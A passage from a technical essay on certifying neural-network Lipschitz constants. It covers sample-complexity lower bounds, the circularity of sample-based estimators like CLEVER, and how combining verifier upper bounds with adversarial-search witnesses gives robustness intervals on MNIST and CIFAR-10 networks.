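All of this assumes that the tester knows an upper bound on L. Bachoc and colleagues point out that no finite certificate is possible in general without one, for the same reason that samples could not rule out the hidden cone. Using a method such as CLEVER to supply the bound is therefore circular, because CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz constant from samples, and a certificate from samples requires already knowing an upper bound on that constant.

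Choosing a very large L to be safe requires many more evaluations. Doubling L multiplies the number by about 2^d, or 1,024 in ten dimensions, and the lower limit shows that a better algorithm cannot avoid this growth. Bachoc and colleagues leave open whether random sampling could reduce the number of evaluations if the certificate had to hold only with a stated probability.

Learning L from data is about as hard. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, consider functions on a cube of side M whose second derivatives never exceed K in size. Suppose an algorithm estimates L to within τ for every such function. In the ℓ2 norm, it needs at least

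n ≥ ( MK / (20τ) )^d

exact evaluations, according to Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, a thesis that contains the full proofs. If MK is 200 times the permitted error, this is 10^d, or ten billion in ten dimensions. The limit also applies to algorithms that choose each input in light of earlier results, so steering the search does not remove it in the worst case.

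The formula also gives the smallest error that n evaluations can guarantee, MK/(20 n^(1/d)). A CLEVER run uses 512,000 gradients. Even if each counts as 785 evaluations, enough to estimate all 784 partial derivatives, the run lowers this minimum error by only 2.5% compared with a single evaluation. A particular network may be much easier than the worst case, but the tester would have to know that to guarantee a smaller error.

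Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the lower limit up to a constant factor. It divides the cube into small cells, fits a plane to the function in each cell by least squares and returns the steepest slope. If the evaluations have normally distributed noise, halving the error takes about 2^(d+4) times as many evaluations instead of 2^d. These guarantees require the tester to assume K, a bound on the second derivatives, instead of a bound on L. A ReLU network does not satisfy this condition because it has kinks.

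Control engineers face the same problem when they estimate L from recorded data. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, calculate slopes between pairs of recorded points, smooth the distribution of those slopes and use its upper end as the estimate. They have to assume that the region spanned by the data contains the steepest slope. This holds for their example, 1.5 sin(q), if the data lie on both sides of zero, but someone who does not know the function cannot check the assumption.

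A sample can support a lower bound on L. In *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, Keslin (2026) studies simulations with random noise. For each candidate constant, Keslin tests whether any function with that constant could plausibly have produced the data. The smallest candidate that passes is a lower confidence bound, although the paper's title calls it an upper one. Keslin proves that it converges to the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows, and explains that an upper bound is impossible unless the sample covers every input.

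The error probability α limits how often the estimate may exceed the true constant, but does not ensure that it ever does. Accepting a higher α therefore does not guarantee an upper bound, although Keslin suggests that it could turn the lower bound into one "in some sense".

### Closing in from both sides

Search and proof are most useful together. When a verifier cannot prove a limit on the output change, it often returns a pair of inputs that seems to violate that limit. The tester can check the pair by running both inputs through the network. If the violation is real, the pair is a witness that raises the lower bound on S(ε). If not, the verifier splits the problem further.

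A witness also reduces the work of proving the bound. In the two-neuron network, the pair (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) is a witness with an output change of 0.2. The case Δa ≤ 0 has an upper bound of 0.15, which is below 0.2, so the verifier can skip it. The other case has an upper bound of 0.2, which the witness already reaches, so the verifier can stop searching.

For most networks the two bounds do not meet, so the result is an interval. On the smallest MNIST network, the interval for the first output is 0.347 to 0.446. If an engineer can tolerate a change of 0.5, the upper bound proves that the network is acceptable. If the engineer can tolerate only 0.3, the search has already found a pair of inputs that exceeds the limit. A tolerance of 0.4 is undecided, and the engineer can continue the search, continue splitting or retrain the network. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, every tolerance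 between 1.136 and 848 is undecided. A report should give both ends of the interval, because the attack result alone would make that network look safe and the proven bound alone would make it look extremely fragile. It should also state ε, the norm and the domain for which each end holds.
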